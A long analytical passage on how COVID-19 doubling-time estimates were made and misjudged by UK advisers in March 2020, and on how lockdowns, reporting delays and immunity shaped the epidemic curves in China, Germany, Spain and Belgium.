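In late February a SAGE summary, *Current understanding COVID-19 compared with NRSA pandemic influenza* (2020), gave a doubling time of 4 to 5 days in China. On 2 March, SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) gave 4 to 6 days for Wuhan. The modellers warned that the figure might differ in the UK, and that accurate British estimates would take weeks once the virus was spreading widely. There was no agreed British estimate, so the Wuhan figure was used instead.

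On 13 March SAGE learned that its modellers' data were 5 to 7 days old, so the UK had more cases than SAGE had thought. According to the *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), the country was further along the curve but on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory". Data that are six days old miss half of all cases if cases double every six days, and three quarters if they double every three. SAGE attributed the whole surprise to late data and did not change its growth rate estimate, missing a clue that cases might be doubling faster than it assumed.

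Three days later the *SAGE 16 minutes* (2020) put the doubling time at 5 to 6 days, and on 18 March the *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) called 5 to 7 days a reasonable assumption. The latter also state that the UK was following broadly the same exponential growth rate as Italy. Those two statements conflict, because Italy's cases had doubled about every three days before its measures took hold.

A government dashboard from about 23 March, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), still gave SAGE's doubling time of 5 to 7 days next to a total of 6,650 confirmed cases. The total had been 1,950 on 17 March, so cases had doubled every 3.4 days over those six days. Starting from 1,950, SAGE's range would have given a forecast of 3,500 to 4,500 cases, a third to a half too low. The doubling time of 2.77 days that modellers in Manchester presented on 20 March would have given about 8,700, which is about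 30% too high.

### How far behind Italy?

On 12 March Vallance told the public that the UK was "maybe four weeks or so behind" Italy. The *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020), from two days earlier, give 4 to 5 weeks. This lag is a calculation that depends on the doubling time. If Italy has k times as many daily deaths as the UK, and both countries follow the same exponential, the UK is log₂(k) doublings behind, and multiplying by the doubling time gives the lag in days.

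In *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy*, the mathematical biologist Kit Yates calculated how far the UK was behind Italy on 14 March, when the UK reported 10 deaths and Italy reported 285. Italy's figure was 28.5 times the UK's, or 4.8 doublings. A doubling time of six days would put the UK 29 days behind, while a doubling time of three days would put it about 14 days behind. On 28 March, exactly two weeks later, the UK reported 260 deaths, close to Italy's 285.

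Ten deaths is a small number to base an estimate on. If the UK had reported 20 that day, the gap with Italy would have been one doubling time shorter, which is three days at the faster growth rate and six at the slower. The choice of doubling time still affected the gap more than this noise did. By 18 March SAGE had changed its estimate of the gap to 2 to 4 weeks, which on Yates's numbers corresponds to doubling times of 2.9 to 5.8 days. The faster growth rate was therefore consistent with SAGE's estimate of the gap but not with its stated doubling time.

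### What the number did to the plans

Also on 18 March, the Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, sent the Prime Minister a paper on London, quoted in evidence from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). London had 800 intensive care beds, and COVID-19 patients already occupied more than 100 of them. Whitty wrote that the beds would be full in 15 days if numbers doubled every 5 to 6 days. Going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings, so with a three-day doubling time the beds would fill in nine days.

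SAGE also tied its measures to intensive care numbers. On 10 March it proposed that people with symptoms should isolate at home once the UK had seen about 100 intensive care cases, and that whole households should isolate at between 100 and 300. It expected the second step to come one to three weeks after the first. Growth from 100 to 300 takes nine or ten days if cases double every six days, but less than five days if they double every three. At the faster rate, the plan left almost no time to see whether the first step had worked before the second was due.

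The error also affected estimates of how many people already had the virus. *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023), a post on the modeller's blog julesandjames, gives an example with a 12-day delay between infection and the reported test result. If today's figures show 100 cases, 100 people caught the virus 12 days ago. With a three-day doubling time, new infections have doubled four times since then, so 1,600 people catch it today. With a five-day doubling time, about 530 people catch it today, and the number takes another eight days to reach 1,600. Changing the estimate from five days to three therefore meant that the epidemic was eight days further along than previously thought.

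Faster growth also usually implies a higher R0, which makes the epidemic harder to control. The same post compares an R0 of 2.4 with one of 3.2, which it roughly equates with a three-day doubling time. Cutting contacts to 40% of normal reduces R to 0.96 in the first case but only to 1.28 in the second. Getting R below 1 in the second case requires cutting contacts to about 30%, which is much harder when people still live with their families and some have to go to work.

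### A straight line through the case counts

On 20 March, a group at the University of Manchester presented a very simple model to SPI-M. In *UK covid-19 predictions*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues ran a linear regression on the logarithm of cumulative confirmed cases and got a growth rate of about 0.25 a day, or a doubling time of 2.77 days. They then multiplied the curve by fixed shares taken from Italian data, assuming that 40% of confirmed cases would go to hospital, 10% would need intensive care and 5% would die.

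They estimated that the National Health Service would run out of beds in ten days, assuming that the number of intensive care beds would rise from 4,000 to 7,000, with two thirds free for COVID-19 patients. Without the extra 3,000 beds, the estimate was seven or eight days, so adding them would have delayed the shortage by two or three days. The group presented the projection as a baseline with no control measures. Control measures then slowed the epidemic, so nobody can check the ten-day estimate against what happened.

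According to the document, Italian cases were also doubling about every 5.5 to 6 days after local lockdowns and school closures. British planners were assuming a similar rate for an epidemic that nobody was trying to stop.

SPI-M revised its estimate the same day. According to SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), intensive care cases were doubling every 3 to 5 days, and London would very likely run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month even if new measures began at once. Pellis and colleagues later recalled that Public Health England had brought its own three-day estimate to the meeting, and that the consensus shifted because two independent analyses agreed. On 23 March the *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) gave a doubling time of 3 to 4 days for intensive care patients and raised the estimated reproduction number to between 2.6 and 2.8. By 29 March the government's *Reasonable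 Worst Case Planning Scenario* (2020) assumed a doubling time of 3.3 days.

The two sides still disagreed about R0. The Manchester group estimated about 4.5 from its growth rate, which would mean preventing 78% of transmission to stop the epidemic growing. SAGE's estimate of about 2.7 would mean preventing 63%.

### Which days to fit

As in Ma's simulated outbreak, the result depends on which days the analyst includes. For the published version of the Manchester work, Pellis and colleagues fitted a nine-day window in every country. Cases that double every three days rise eightfold in nine days, so the trend stands out clearly from daily noise. A new measure also takes about nine days to show in the counts. Their average doubling time of just under three days did not depend on a few odd countries, since dropping the three to six least convincing fits made it only slightly shorter.

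Pellis and colleagues also fitted a more flexible curve that let the growth rate change over time and adjusted for the day of the week. In the five worst-hit European countries, the estimated doubling time started between 2 and 3.5 days and then lengthened. Italian confirmed cases doubled in just over three days in late February and in about four by early March. A forecaster who fitted only the latest Italian data in mid-March would have got a doubling time of between five and six days, and might have taken this as support for SAGE's figure.

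To check against Italian hospital data, the group estimated daily admissions from changes in the number of occupied beds, assuming that few patients had yet gone home. Admissions doubled every two to three days, at least as fast as cases, and extra testing of people with mild symptoms cannot explain that growth in admissions.

British modellers had the window problem with their own data. On 19 March, Jombart, Jit and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID-19 ICU demand in England*, estimated the doubling time from patients whom doctors had found mainly through intensive care. They ran almost the same regression as the Manchester group and got seven days, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 41.4. Reports of patients took a week to arrive on average and up to two weeks, so the team used only data old enough to be complete. This was careful, but it meant the forecast relied on the very few patients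 who had fallen ill by about 3 March. The later version, *Forecasting critical care bed requirements for COVID-19 patients in England*, notes that the growth rate was lower than other estimates and may reflect under-reporting in a new system.

Some of the same researchers, at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, later refitted an exponential to critical care admissions. They combined the early database with a newer hospital one covering 15 to 20 March, and allowed for the delay between symptoms and admission. The estimated doubling time fell from 7 days to 2.8 (interval 2.4 to 3.1). The new fit implied that about 464,000 people in the UK had caught the virus by 23 March, when the official count was 6,650.

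That estimate has problems too. The two databases did not record admissions equally well, and if the newer one recorded a larger share of patients, combining them would exaggerate the growth. The model also estimated that 1,261 patients were in critical care on 23 March, 75% more than hospitals reported. But several other sources also produced estimates of about three days, and the seven-day estimate was so imprecise that its interval included four days.

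### Could anyone have known by mid-March?

It's easy to find the right window afterwards, but two modellers from outside epidemiology tested what the data could have supported at the time, using only UK daily case counts from 1 to 14 March. They used the SIR model with an added group for people who are infected but not yet infectious. They gave each uncertain quantity, such as R0 or the infectious period, a wide range of plausible values and kept the combinations that fitted the counts. Economists and climate scientists would recognise this as ordinary calibration.

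The estimated doubling time was 2.8 days, with a range of 2.3 to 3.7. R0 was much less certain, between 2.3 and 4.7, because one growth rate fits many values of R0. Fixing the average gap between successive infections at 6.5 days, the value SAGE's modellers used, raised the best estimate of R0 from 3.5 to 4.0 but hardly changed the doubling time.

They then ran the same model with the settings of *Report 9*, the influential Imperial College London study of 16 March. With those settings, it underestimated daily deaths at the end of March by more than a factor of ten, while the calibrated version followed them closely. The two runs differed in the growth rate that went in, so the comparison is little evidence against detailed models as such. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial group, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that a much simpler model later gave almost identical results to the elaborate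 simulation behind the report.

Ferguson also disputes how slow that growth rate was. Critics usually put the report's doubling time at just over five days, but Ferguson gives 3.8 to 5, depending on R0. The same R0 and average time between infections can give different doubling times. With an R0 of 2.4 and an average of 6.5 days between infections, cases double every 5.1 days if the interval is always the same, but every 3.2 days if it varies as in the SIR model. If Ferguson is right, SAGE's range of 5 to 7 days started at the slowest doubling time in the report its members had just read.

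The strongest evidence that the advisers could have known their doubling time was wrong comes from other countries. The same two modellers fitted straight lines to the logarithm of daily cases in Italy, Spain and France, and got doubling times of 3.3, 2.1 and 2.7 days. Using only data up to 7 March hardly changed the results. British figures also showed rapid growth, even without a regression. Yates notes that the UK reported 64 new cases on 8 March and 342 on 14 March, more than a fivefold rise in six days.

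### Why the advisers distrusted the counts

The advisers had seen those numbers. On 13 March John Edmunds, an epidemiologist on both committees, said on television that a crude reading of the data gave a doubling time of 2.5 days. He thought the real figure was about five days, because officials were tracing more contacts and so finding more cases. *Trouble in the trough* (Pearce, 2020) quotes the exchange.

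The suspicion was reasonable, because until mid-March the UK mostly tested people who had travelled to high-risk places or had met a confirmed case, and officials kept adding places to the list. Ferguson told the Inquiry that wider testing finds more cases even when infections are level, and doubted that the UK had a working surveillance system before 16 March. The hospital data used instead were unstable. SAGE's minutes give 87 intensive care cases in the UK on 17 March, while Jombart and colleagues counted 163 patients in critical care in England alone that day. On 20 March SPI-M-O also raised the possibility that the virus was spreading quickly inside hospitals and more slowly outside them.

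But Edmunds's explanation required a very large change in testing. If cases double every 2.5 days and infections every 5, the share of infections that officials find has to double every five days, which is a sevenfold rise in two weeks. That could happen briefly in one country, but it is much less likely that Italy, Spain and France all expanded testing at about that pace in the same few weeks, and that Italian intensive care admissions rose just as fast for some other reason.

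Two other things may explain why the Wuhan doubling time was too long for Europe. The Manchester group suspected that Wuhan's growth looked slow because infected people left the city for the Chinese New Year, which removed them from its count much as recovery would. They estimated growth rates of 0.18 a day for Wuhan and 0.22 to 0.24 for China as a whole, but called this explanation a theory still to verify. Ferguson points to a mutation, D614G, in the version of the virus that dominated Europe's first wave. The mutation may have contributed, but some early estimates of the doubling time in China were also short. Ferguson had told another advisory group on 28 January that Chinese cases seemed to be doubling every three to four days.

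Pearce's criticism holds even if the data were as bad as the advisers say. Edmunds's own group published a model in which R0 was 2.7 and could credibly be as high as 3.9, but ministers and the public heard a doubling time of about five days with little sign of that uncertainty. Because the data were poor, the advisers should have given ministers a wide range of doubling times that included three days. Yates reports that some groups in SPI-M had calculated shorter doubling times earlier but could not persuade the others.

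### When the advice changed

Vallance later gave MPs a different order of events, in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). He said SPI-M saw in mid-March that the doubling time had fallen to three days, and SAGE then advised the government, on 16 or 18 March, to bring in the remaining measures as soon as possible. If SAGE knew about the three-day figure on 16 March, ministers took another week to act on it. If it found out between 20 and 23 March, much of the delay came from the scientists' own estimate.

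SAGE's minutes support part of Vallance's account. On 16 March SAGE advised more social distancing "as soon as possible", and the government asked people that day to avoid pubs and theatres. But the minutes still put the doubling time at 5 to 6 days, and the next meeting's minutes put it at 5 to 7 days. The three-day estimate first appears in the papers of 20 March. Ferguson's explanation fits the documents better. The health service had told SAGE on 13 March that it could not cope with the expected number of patients, and early intensive care data suggested that the epidemic was further advanced than previously thought. The advisers learned that the epidemic was larger than they had believed several days before they accepted that it was also growing faster.

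The blog julesandjames (2023) goes further and finds no evidence that SAGE was calling for urgent and strict action from 16 March. That seems too strong about urgency, given the wording of the minutes, but it is fair about strictness, because SAGE still thought on 18 March that the measures already announced should have a significant effect if people complied.

Soon after SPI-M accepted the faster figure, the government closed pubs and restaurants on 20 March and announced a national lockdown on 23 March. Pellis and colleagues believe that the new estimate was key evidence for both decisions. If the evidence was already strong by 14 March, the wrong number delayed action by about a week, long enough for infections growing at the faster rate to rise fivefold. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates that acting a week earlier would have meant 34,000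 fewer deaths in England.

The wrong doubling time accounts for only part of that week. Until 13 March SAGE was working on how to flatten the epidemic's peak, and its members agreed that day that suppressing the virus completely would only lead to a second peak. A correct doubling time on 10 March would have brought the plan to flatten the peak forward by weeks, but might not have led to a lockdown.

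## What happens to the curve once interventions begin?

Reported cases in Hubei kept rising for about two weeks after the lockdown of January 2020, and daily new cases in Italy were still rising more than a week after the national lockdown. Most of these cases were people who had caught the virus before the lockdowns began, so the daily count at first made the lockdowns seem to be failing and the earlier trend seem to be continuing.

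### A new slope

Closing schools or banning gatherings lowers the infection rate β because infected people meet fewer others. Isolating cases sooner raises the recovery rate γ because infected people have fewer days in which to pass the virus on. Either change lowers the growth rate r, and once β is below γ, r is negative and the epidemic shrinks.

In the earlier example, the epidemic doubles every 3 days, with β at 0.43 and γ at 0.2. If people halve their contacts, β falls to about 0.215 and r to about 0.015. Infections still grow, but take about 45 days to double. If people cut their contacts by 65%, β falls to 0.15 and r to −0.05, and infections halve every two weeks.

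On a log plot, each of these outcomes is another straight line, because the epidemic is still exponential after the change point but with a different r. A forecaster who fitted r to the earlier data has the wrong value for the later period.

### The detection delay

Infections follow the new slope from the day people change their behaviour, but the case count takes much longer to reflect it. An infected person has to develop symptoms, get a test or a hospital bed, and then wait for a result. Pellis and colleagues put the average time from infection to symptoms at about 5 days. From symptoms to hospital took another 5.1 days on average in the UK, 4.4 in Hong Kong and 2.6 in Singapore. In the UK and Hong Kong, the two stages together took at least 9 days, which is three doublings at the European growth rate. The count can therefore rise eightfold before a measure shows any effect, however well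 it works.

They checked this against two epidemics by fitting an exponential to daily cases before the first national measure and extending it. In the UK, that measure was the advice of 13 March to stay at home with symptoms. Cases kept growing at a rate of about 0.24 per day for nine more days, then fell below the extended curve. Italian cases did much the same after schools closed nationwide on 5 March. Neither date cleanly marks the start of interventions, since northern Italy had had local lockdowns since February and the UK added stronger measures within days. The nine-day lag is consistent with the medical delays, but it doesn't identify which measure slowed the growth.

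Other countries had similar lags. Antunes, Peres and colleagues (2020), in *Progression of confirmed COVID-19 cases after the implementation of control measures*, searched automatically for breaks in the curves of cumulative cases. The first break came 11 days after the lockdown in Hubei, about 8 days after isolation began in the rest of China, and 8 days after the government recommended social isolation in South Korea. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Outbreak analysis with a logistic growth model shows COVID-19 suppression dynamics*, found that case totals in China rose fastest about 10 days after suppression began.

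The lag also comes from spread within households, which continues for a while because a lockdown keeps infected people at home with their families. Pellis and colleagues think this helps explain the two weeks in Hubei. Patients also stay in hospital for a long time, so bed occupancy and deaths keep climbing after infections have started to fall.

Because of this delay, planners have to act while cases are well below the level they want to avoid. If hospitals can cope with 8,000 new cases a day, cases double every three days, and measures take nine days to have an effect, the measures have to start at 1,000 new cases a day, when the hospitals look nearly empty.

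The same delay is a big reason exponential forecasts did so well a week ahead. Nearly everyone who will enter the count in the next few days has already caught the virus, so a forecast shorter than the detection delay mostly predicts when those people will get their test results. Government action today can't make such a forecast much less accurate. A forecast longer than the delay depends on infections that have not happened yet.

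### Why the fit looks best just before it fails

Suppose a country reports 1,000 new cases a day, doubling every 3 days, and on day 0 introduces a measure that changes the daily growth rate of infections, r, to −0.05. Assume every infection is reported exactly nine days after it occurs.

| Day | Old trend | Reported cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
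| 6 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 |
| 9 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1 |
| 12 | 16,000 | 6,900 | 2.3 |
| 14 | 25,400 | 6,200 | 4.1 |
| 21 | 128,000 | 4,400 | 29 |
| 28 | 645,000 | 3,100 | 208 |

The epidemic has been shrinking since day 0, but the dashboard shows exponential growth until day 9. An analyst who refits the line on day 9 has nine more points than on day 0, all exactly on the line, so the statistical uncertainty in the slope is smaller than it was on day 0.

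Suppose the analyst has also published a seven-day forecast every day. By day 9, the forecasts made up to day 2 have come due, and all were right. The seven forecasts made from day 3 to day 9 are still pending, and all will be wrong. The last predicts 40,300 cases for day 16, when the country will report about 5,600.

After day 9 the ratio between the line and the count grows by about 32% a day, because the two slopes differ by 0.28. In real data, the gap would be hard to detect for the first day or two. On day 10 the count is 24% below the line, but an ordinary weekend can cause a drop that large because laboratories and health offices report fewer cases then. By day 12 the count is 57% below the line, which a weekend is unlikely to explain.

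An analyst who plots the cumulative count sees the change even later. On day 14, when daily cases are a quarter of what the old trend predicts, the running total is about 70,000, compared with 110,000 on the old trend. That gap is small enough to be mistaken for a slight error in the slope.

The example makes the break easier to see than it would be in practice. Real delays vary from person to person, so a sharp break in infections appears in the case count as a gradual bend. The curve starts to bend before the average delay has passed, because cases with short delays already reflect the slowdown. Meanwhile, cases with long delays are still being added from the period of fast growth. In the first days, the bend looks much like noise.

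### Reconstructing the infections

Statisticians can later partly correct for the delay between infection and diagnosis. To calculate the expected number of diagnoses on a given day, they multiply the number of infections on each earlier day by the probability that an infection from that day is diagnosed on this one, then add the results. If they know these probabilities, they can use a computer to search for the infection curve that best reproduces the diagnoses. This method, called back-projection, dates from research on HIV, where years pass between infection and an AIDS diagnosis.

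*Back-projection of COVID-19 diagnosis counts to assess infection incidence and control measures* (Marschner, 2020) used daily diagnoses in Australia to estimate when people were infected. The assumed delay from infection to diagnosis averaged 7.2 days and exceeded 15 days for one person in twenty. Daily diagnoses kept rising after Australia closed its borders on 20 March and shut many businesses on 23 March, but estimated infections had peaked around 20 March. At the height of the outbreak, between half and three quarters of the people infected so far had not yet been diagnosed.

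Marschner also moved the break in the infection curve a week later and a week earlier. The later break gave 35,050 total infections, almost five times the original estimate, and the earlier break gave 1,735.

Few of the people infected in the past week have been tested yet, so back-projected estimates are least certain for the most recent days, which are the ones a forecaster cares about most. In April the method can show that infections peaked on 20 March, but it could not have shown this on 21 March.

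### Growth with the square of time

A single cut in contacts gives a new straight line on a log plot, but Weber and colleagues had found that cases in the Chinese provinces grew as a power of time, which gives a curve. *Effective containment explains subexponential growth in recent confirmed COVID-19 cases in China* (Maier and Brockmann, 2020) reports much the same pattern. In Hubei, after a short exponential phase, cases grew as a power of time with an exponent of 2.3 between 24 January and 9 February. In the other badly affected provinces, growth followed a power law from the start of reporting, typically with an exponent of 2.1 ± 0.3.

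When a total grows with the square of time, its daily growth rate is 2 divided by the number of days elapsed, so it falls from 40% on day 5 to 20% on day 10 and 10% on day 20. A time exponent of 2.1 corresponds to a p of about 0.52 in the generalised-growth equation of Viboud and colleagues.

Maier and Brockmann explain the pattern by adding two processes to the SIR model. Infected people with symptoms go into quarantine at a rate q per day. Everyone, healthy or infected, also withdraws from public life at a rate c per day, because of curfews, closed workplaces or their own caution. With S and I now standing for shares of the population, the equations are

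dS/dt = −βSI − cS

dI/dt = βSI − (γ + q + c) I.

Early on, so few people are infected that withdrawal accounts for nearly all of the fall in S, and S is close to e^(−ct). The growth rate of infections at time t is then

r(t) = βe^(−ct) − (γ + q + c).

Quarantining infected people (q) lowers the growth rate by a fixed amount, so the line on the log plot becomes less steep but stays straight. When healthy people withdraw from contact (c), the number who can be infected shrinks every day, so the growth rate keeps falling and the line keeps bending until infections peak and fall. In this model, growth slower than exponential is therefore a sign that uninfected people are avoiding contact.

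The Hubei fit in *Effective containment explains sub-exponential growth in confirmed cases of recent COVID-19 outbreak* (Maier and Brockmann, preprint, 19 February 2020) implies that c was about 0.07, meaning that 7% of the people still in circulation withdrew each day. With this fit, r starts at 0.54 a day, falls to 0.20 by day 8 and reaches zero on about day 16. Counting from 21 January, undetected infections peak on about 6 or 7 February, in line with the preprint's date for the peak.

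Using only data from before 12 February, the model predicted that confirmed cases would level off at 51,000 in Hubei and 12,600 in the rest of mainland China. By 28 March the counts had levelled off at 67,800 and 13,600. The forecast was 7% too low for the other provinces and 25% too low for Hubei, but on 12 February the authorities had changed the definition of a case in Hubei, which added about 15,000 cases in a day. Without those cases, the Hubei forecast was 4% too low. The preprint had warned that its totals would probably be too low, because nobody can keep a whole population isolated for as long as the model assumes.

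Hubei's case count was 270 on 21 January and 11,000 on 2 February. An exponential curve through those two points reaches about 240,000 by 12 February, more than four times the province's final total of laboratory-confirmed cases.

That is a good result, though the timing helped Maier and Brockmann. Counts had started to fall away from the power law in early February, so the model was extending a slowdown already in its data. Estimating c in January, before people had begun to withdraw, would have been much harder.

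The fit is also weaker evidence for the mechanism than it looks. Very different parameter values give nearly the same curve, and so do two simpler versions of the model, though in every version that fits, the number of people the virus can reach falls quickly. The preprint reports that the model reproduces the power law only if R0 is about 6 or more, but most official estimates at the time were between 2 and 3. The starting growth rate of 0.54 a day for Hubei means a doubling time of 1.3 days, about half the 2.7 days that Zou and colleagues estimated for China's early phase.

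Researchers disagree about whether the provinces skipped the exponential phase. *Harnessing peak transmission around symptom onset for non-pharmaceutical intervention and containment* reports that daily cases in nearly all provinces grew exponentially at about 0.3 a day in the first week after Wuhan's lockdown, mostly because infected travellers had arrived from Hubei. One week of data is too little to tell reliably whether growth was exponential. If travellers caused much of the growth, the early curve in each province partly reflects Hubei's epidemic and the end of travel out of Hubei.

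The continuous decline in the growth rate is better supported. *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak* tracked the daily growth rate of total cases outside Hubei from 25 January to 14 February and found that its natural logarithm fell by a steady 0.157 a day, so the rate halved every 4.4 days. A total that grows like this levels off by itself. If the rate starts at 0.3 a day, for example, the total levels off at about seven times its initial value.

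Djordjevic, Djordjevic and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding infection progression under strong control measures through universal COVID-19 growth signatures*, found a similar sequence elsewhere. They studied ten countries, including Germany, Turkey and New Zealand, using a model in which people move into a protected group as distancing takes hold. Confirmed cases grew exponentially at first, then as a power of time with an exponent between 1.2 and 1.5, and finally slower than linearly. The middle phase lasted longer where distancing was weaker.

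Their exponents are lower than the Chinese ones, but the comparison means little because the exponent of a power law depends on which day counts as day zero, and they counted from the start of the power-law phase. The growth rate of an exponential does not depend on the starting date.

### Change points in Germany

Another way to model the slowdown is to keep the exponential and let its growth rate change on a few dates. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues, 2020) does this for Germany, using reported cases up to 21 April. In its SIR model, the transmission rate β is constant between change points and shifts to a new value over a few days at each one. The model also includes a reporting delay and a weekly dip at weekends. The researchers estimated the change points and the values of β together with a Bayesian method, which starts with a range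 of plausible values for each quantity and uses the data to narrow it.

They found three change points, on about 7, 16 and 24 March, and a recovery rate of 0.13 a day.

| Period | β per day | Growth per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 March | 0.43 | 30% | 2.6 days |
| 7 to 16 March | 0.25 | 12% | 6 days |
| 16 to 24 March | 0.15 | 2% | 35 days |
| After 24 March | 0.09 | −3% | halves in 23 days |

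On these estimates, the number of infected people roughly tripled between 7 and 24 March. At the original 30% a day, it would have grown about 87-fold.

The median reporting delay was 11.4 days, and each change in behaviour took about three days to complete, so its effect took about two weeks to show in the case count. Dehning and colleagues warned that the same delay would leave Germany "effectively blind" to new growth for nearly two weeks if it lifted its restrictions too far.

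The three dates match the cancellation of large events, the closure of schools and many shops, and the ban on most social contact. Part of that match was built in, because the model started from the assumption that the changes would fall near 9, 16 and 23 March, with a standard deviation of only one day for the last two. Dehning and colleagues repeated the analysis with looser assumptions and got consistent results. But the evidence for a third change point is weak. The model with three change points predicted data points left out of the fit better than the model with two, but by less than the margin of error.

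Two studies soon seriously challenged the German dates. *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany by regression models* (Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues, 2021) used back-projection to estimate when people caught the virus from the dates of their first symptoms, with missing dates filled in statistically. It estimated that infections grew by 32% a day until 5 March and by about 10% a day until 10 March, then shrank by 2% a day, and by 6% a day from 27 March. By this estimate, growth ended almost two weeks before the contact ban. *Change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Wieland, 2020), which also used a change-point analysis, put the reproduction number below 1 from about 19 March.

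Küchenhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the reporting delay, which changed during March. A model that assumes a constant delay therefore puts the bend on the wrong date. Dehning, Spitzner and colleagues replied in *Model-based and model-free characterization of epidemic outbreaks*, where they refitted their model to symptom dates. In the new fit, growth fell more at the first change point and was already about zero after the second, but it was clearly below zero only after the third.

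They also pointed out that a peak in daily infections doesn't prove that the reproduction number R has fallen below 1, a complication the worked example above leaves out. New infections per day are β times the number of infected people. If β suddenly drops by half, new infections also drop by half the next day, because nearly as many people are infected as before. In their simulation, R fell from 3 to 1.15 in a single day, and new infections fell for a while even though the epidemic was still growing.

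The effect is real, but it isn't enough to justify the original dates, because the refit also moved much of the slowdown earlier. The earlier bend is more believable because symptom dates are closer to infection than reporting dates are, although Küchenhoff and colleagues had to fill in 28% of the symptom dates. What caused the bend is a separate question. For a forecaster, the disagreement over dates matters less than what the three analyses share. All of them show that infections stopped growing, or nearly did, at some point between 10 and 24 March, yet the decline in reported cases became clear only after about 5 April.

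A national curve can also combine groups whose curves bend at different times. Among Germans aged 80 and over, infections turned down on about 25 March, two weeks after the national turning point. Küchenhoff and colleagues suggest that younger travellers brought the virus in and that it reached care homes later. A forecast of deaths based on the national bend would have predicted the decline too early.

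### Too few people were immune

Growth would also have slowed if the virus had been running out of people to infect. A forecaster could in principle have predicted when that would happen from the size of the population and an estimate of total infections. A change in contacts can't be predicted this way from earlier counts, so it matters which of the two slowed growth.

In the SIR example that doubles every 3 days, immunity alone doesn't stop growth until a little over half the population is immune. *Disparities in the Evolution of the COVID-19 Pandemic between Spanish Provinces* uses an R0 estimate of 5.7, which would require 82.5% to be immune.

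Antibody surveys show how many people had been infected. *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Spain (ENE-COVID)* (2020) reports that about 5% of the 61,075 people tested in a national survey between 27 April and 11 May 2020 had antibodies. The share was above 10% around Madrid and below 3% on the coast. In Wuhan, *The prevalence of antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 among blood donors in China* found antibodies in 3% of people who gave blood during the lockdown. Britain's Specialist Pharmacy Service, in a study summary titled *Seroprevalence and humoral immune durability*, gives a figure of 6.9% for residents after the first wave.

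The best-timed evidence comes from Belgium. *Seroprevalence of IgG antibodies against SARS-CoV-2* (Herzog, De Bie and colleagues, 2022) reports seven rounds of tests on blood left over from routine medical checks. In the first round, from 30 March to 5 April, 1.8% of the population had antibodies, mostly from infections before the mid-March lockdown. Three weeks later the figure was 5.3%.

With 1.8% of people immune, a doubling time of 3 days becomes 3.1 days, and with 5% immune it becomes 3.3. These increases are much smaller than the slowdowns in Belgium, Spain and Wuhan.

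Saturation could explain the slowdown only if the surveys had missed about nine in ten infections. The Spanish tests found antibodies in roughly nine out of ten people who had tested positive for the virus more than two weeks earlier. Counting everyone who was positive on either of the two tests raises the national figure only to 6.2%. Herzog and colleagues think their own figures may be too low, because they left out hospital samples and because people with respiratory symptoms were not allowed to visit their family doctor during the lockdown.

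A better objection is that the SIR model wrongly assumes people mix at random. People with the most contacts tend to catch the virus first, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly among the rest, so growth could end well before half the population is immune. Saturation may therefore have played some part in the worst-hit places.

The autumn of 2020 is strong evidence that immunity was not the main cause of the spring decline. In Belgium, 4.2% of people had antibodies in mid-October, about as many as in late April, and hospital admissions were rising again. In Spain, 7.1% of people had antibodies in November by one estimate, and 10% according to *How a school holiday led to persistent COVID-19 outbreaks in Europe*. Both figures are higher than in May, and the country had been through another wave in between. If 5% immunity had been enough to stop the virus in April, it should have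 been enough in October too.

In Maier and Brockmann's model, the curve levels off because people stop mixing with others, which has the same effect in the equations as becoming immune. But people who stayed home can still catch the virus when they go back out, so such a plateau lasts only as long as they stay home.

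## Was it policy, private caution or the forecasts themselves that broke the trend?

Growth slowed in the spring of 2020 because people mixed less, and a forecaster needs to know why they did. If government orders were the cause, the forecaster can estimate when case growth will slow by adding the delay between infection and detection to the date of the order. If people were already staying home because they were frightened by the figures, growth slows earlier and without an announcement. If the forecasts alarmed governments and the public, publishing a steep forecast makes it less likely to come true.

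### What 1,700 measures did to growth

Hsiang, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Large-Scale Anti-Contagion Policies on the COVID-19 Pandemic*, borrowed a method economists use to measure how policies affect economic growth. They recorded 1,717 measures, from school closures to travel bans, in cities, provinces and states across China, South Korea, Italy, Iran, France and the United States. For every place and day, they calculated the growth rate as the change in the logarithm of the case count. They then used a regression to estimate how much lower growth was while each kind of measure was in force. Because the regression gives each place its own baseline, it mainly compares each place with itself before the measure.

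"The effect of large-scale anti-contagion policies on the COVID-19 pandemic" estimated that without any policy, cases would have grown by 38% a day, doubling about every two days. It also estimated that the six countries it studied would have had about 62 million more confirmed cases by early April (61 million in the abstract) than the actual total of 1.6 million.

The method assumes that governments did not time their measures to changes in the growth rate. Hsiang and colleagues argue that governments mostly reacted to the total number of cases or to outbreaks elsewhere, or picked a convenient day, such as a Monday for closing schools. That is plausible, but the regression also assumes that nothing else was slowing growth at the same time, which is much harder to accept. If people grew more frightened in the same weeks as governments closed things, the estimated effect of the measures includes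 the effect of the fear. Hsiang and colleagues respond that fear caused by the measures is one of the ways they work. But they also expected growth to stay below its old rate after governments lifted the measures, because people were now so much more aware of the virus.

In 36 Chinese cities, growth in cases fell below its earlier average within three days of the first home isolation order. That was too soon for the order to have caused the drop, given the delay between infection and diagnosis. Earlier caution may explain it, as may the end of travel from Hubei.

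The paper's estimate of growth without policy fell with each version, from 45% a day to 42% and then 38%. Thirty days of growth at 45% produce 4.4 times as many cases as thirty days at 38%. The estimated total of averted cases hardly changed between the last two versions, but only because the estimate for China rose from 27 million to 37 million while South Korea's fell from 20 million to 11.5 million.

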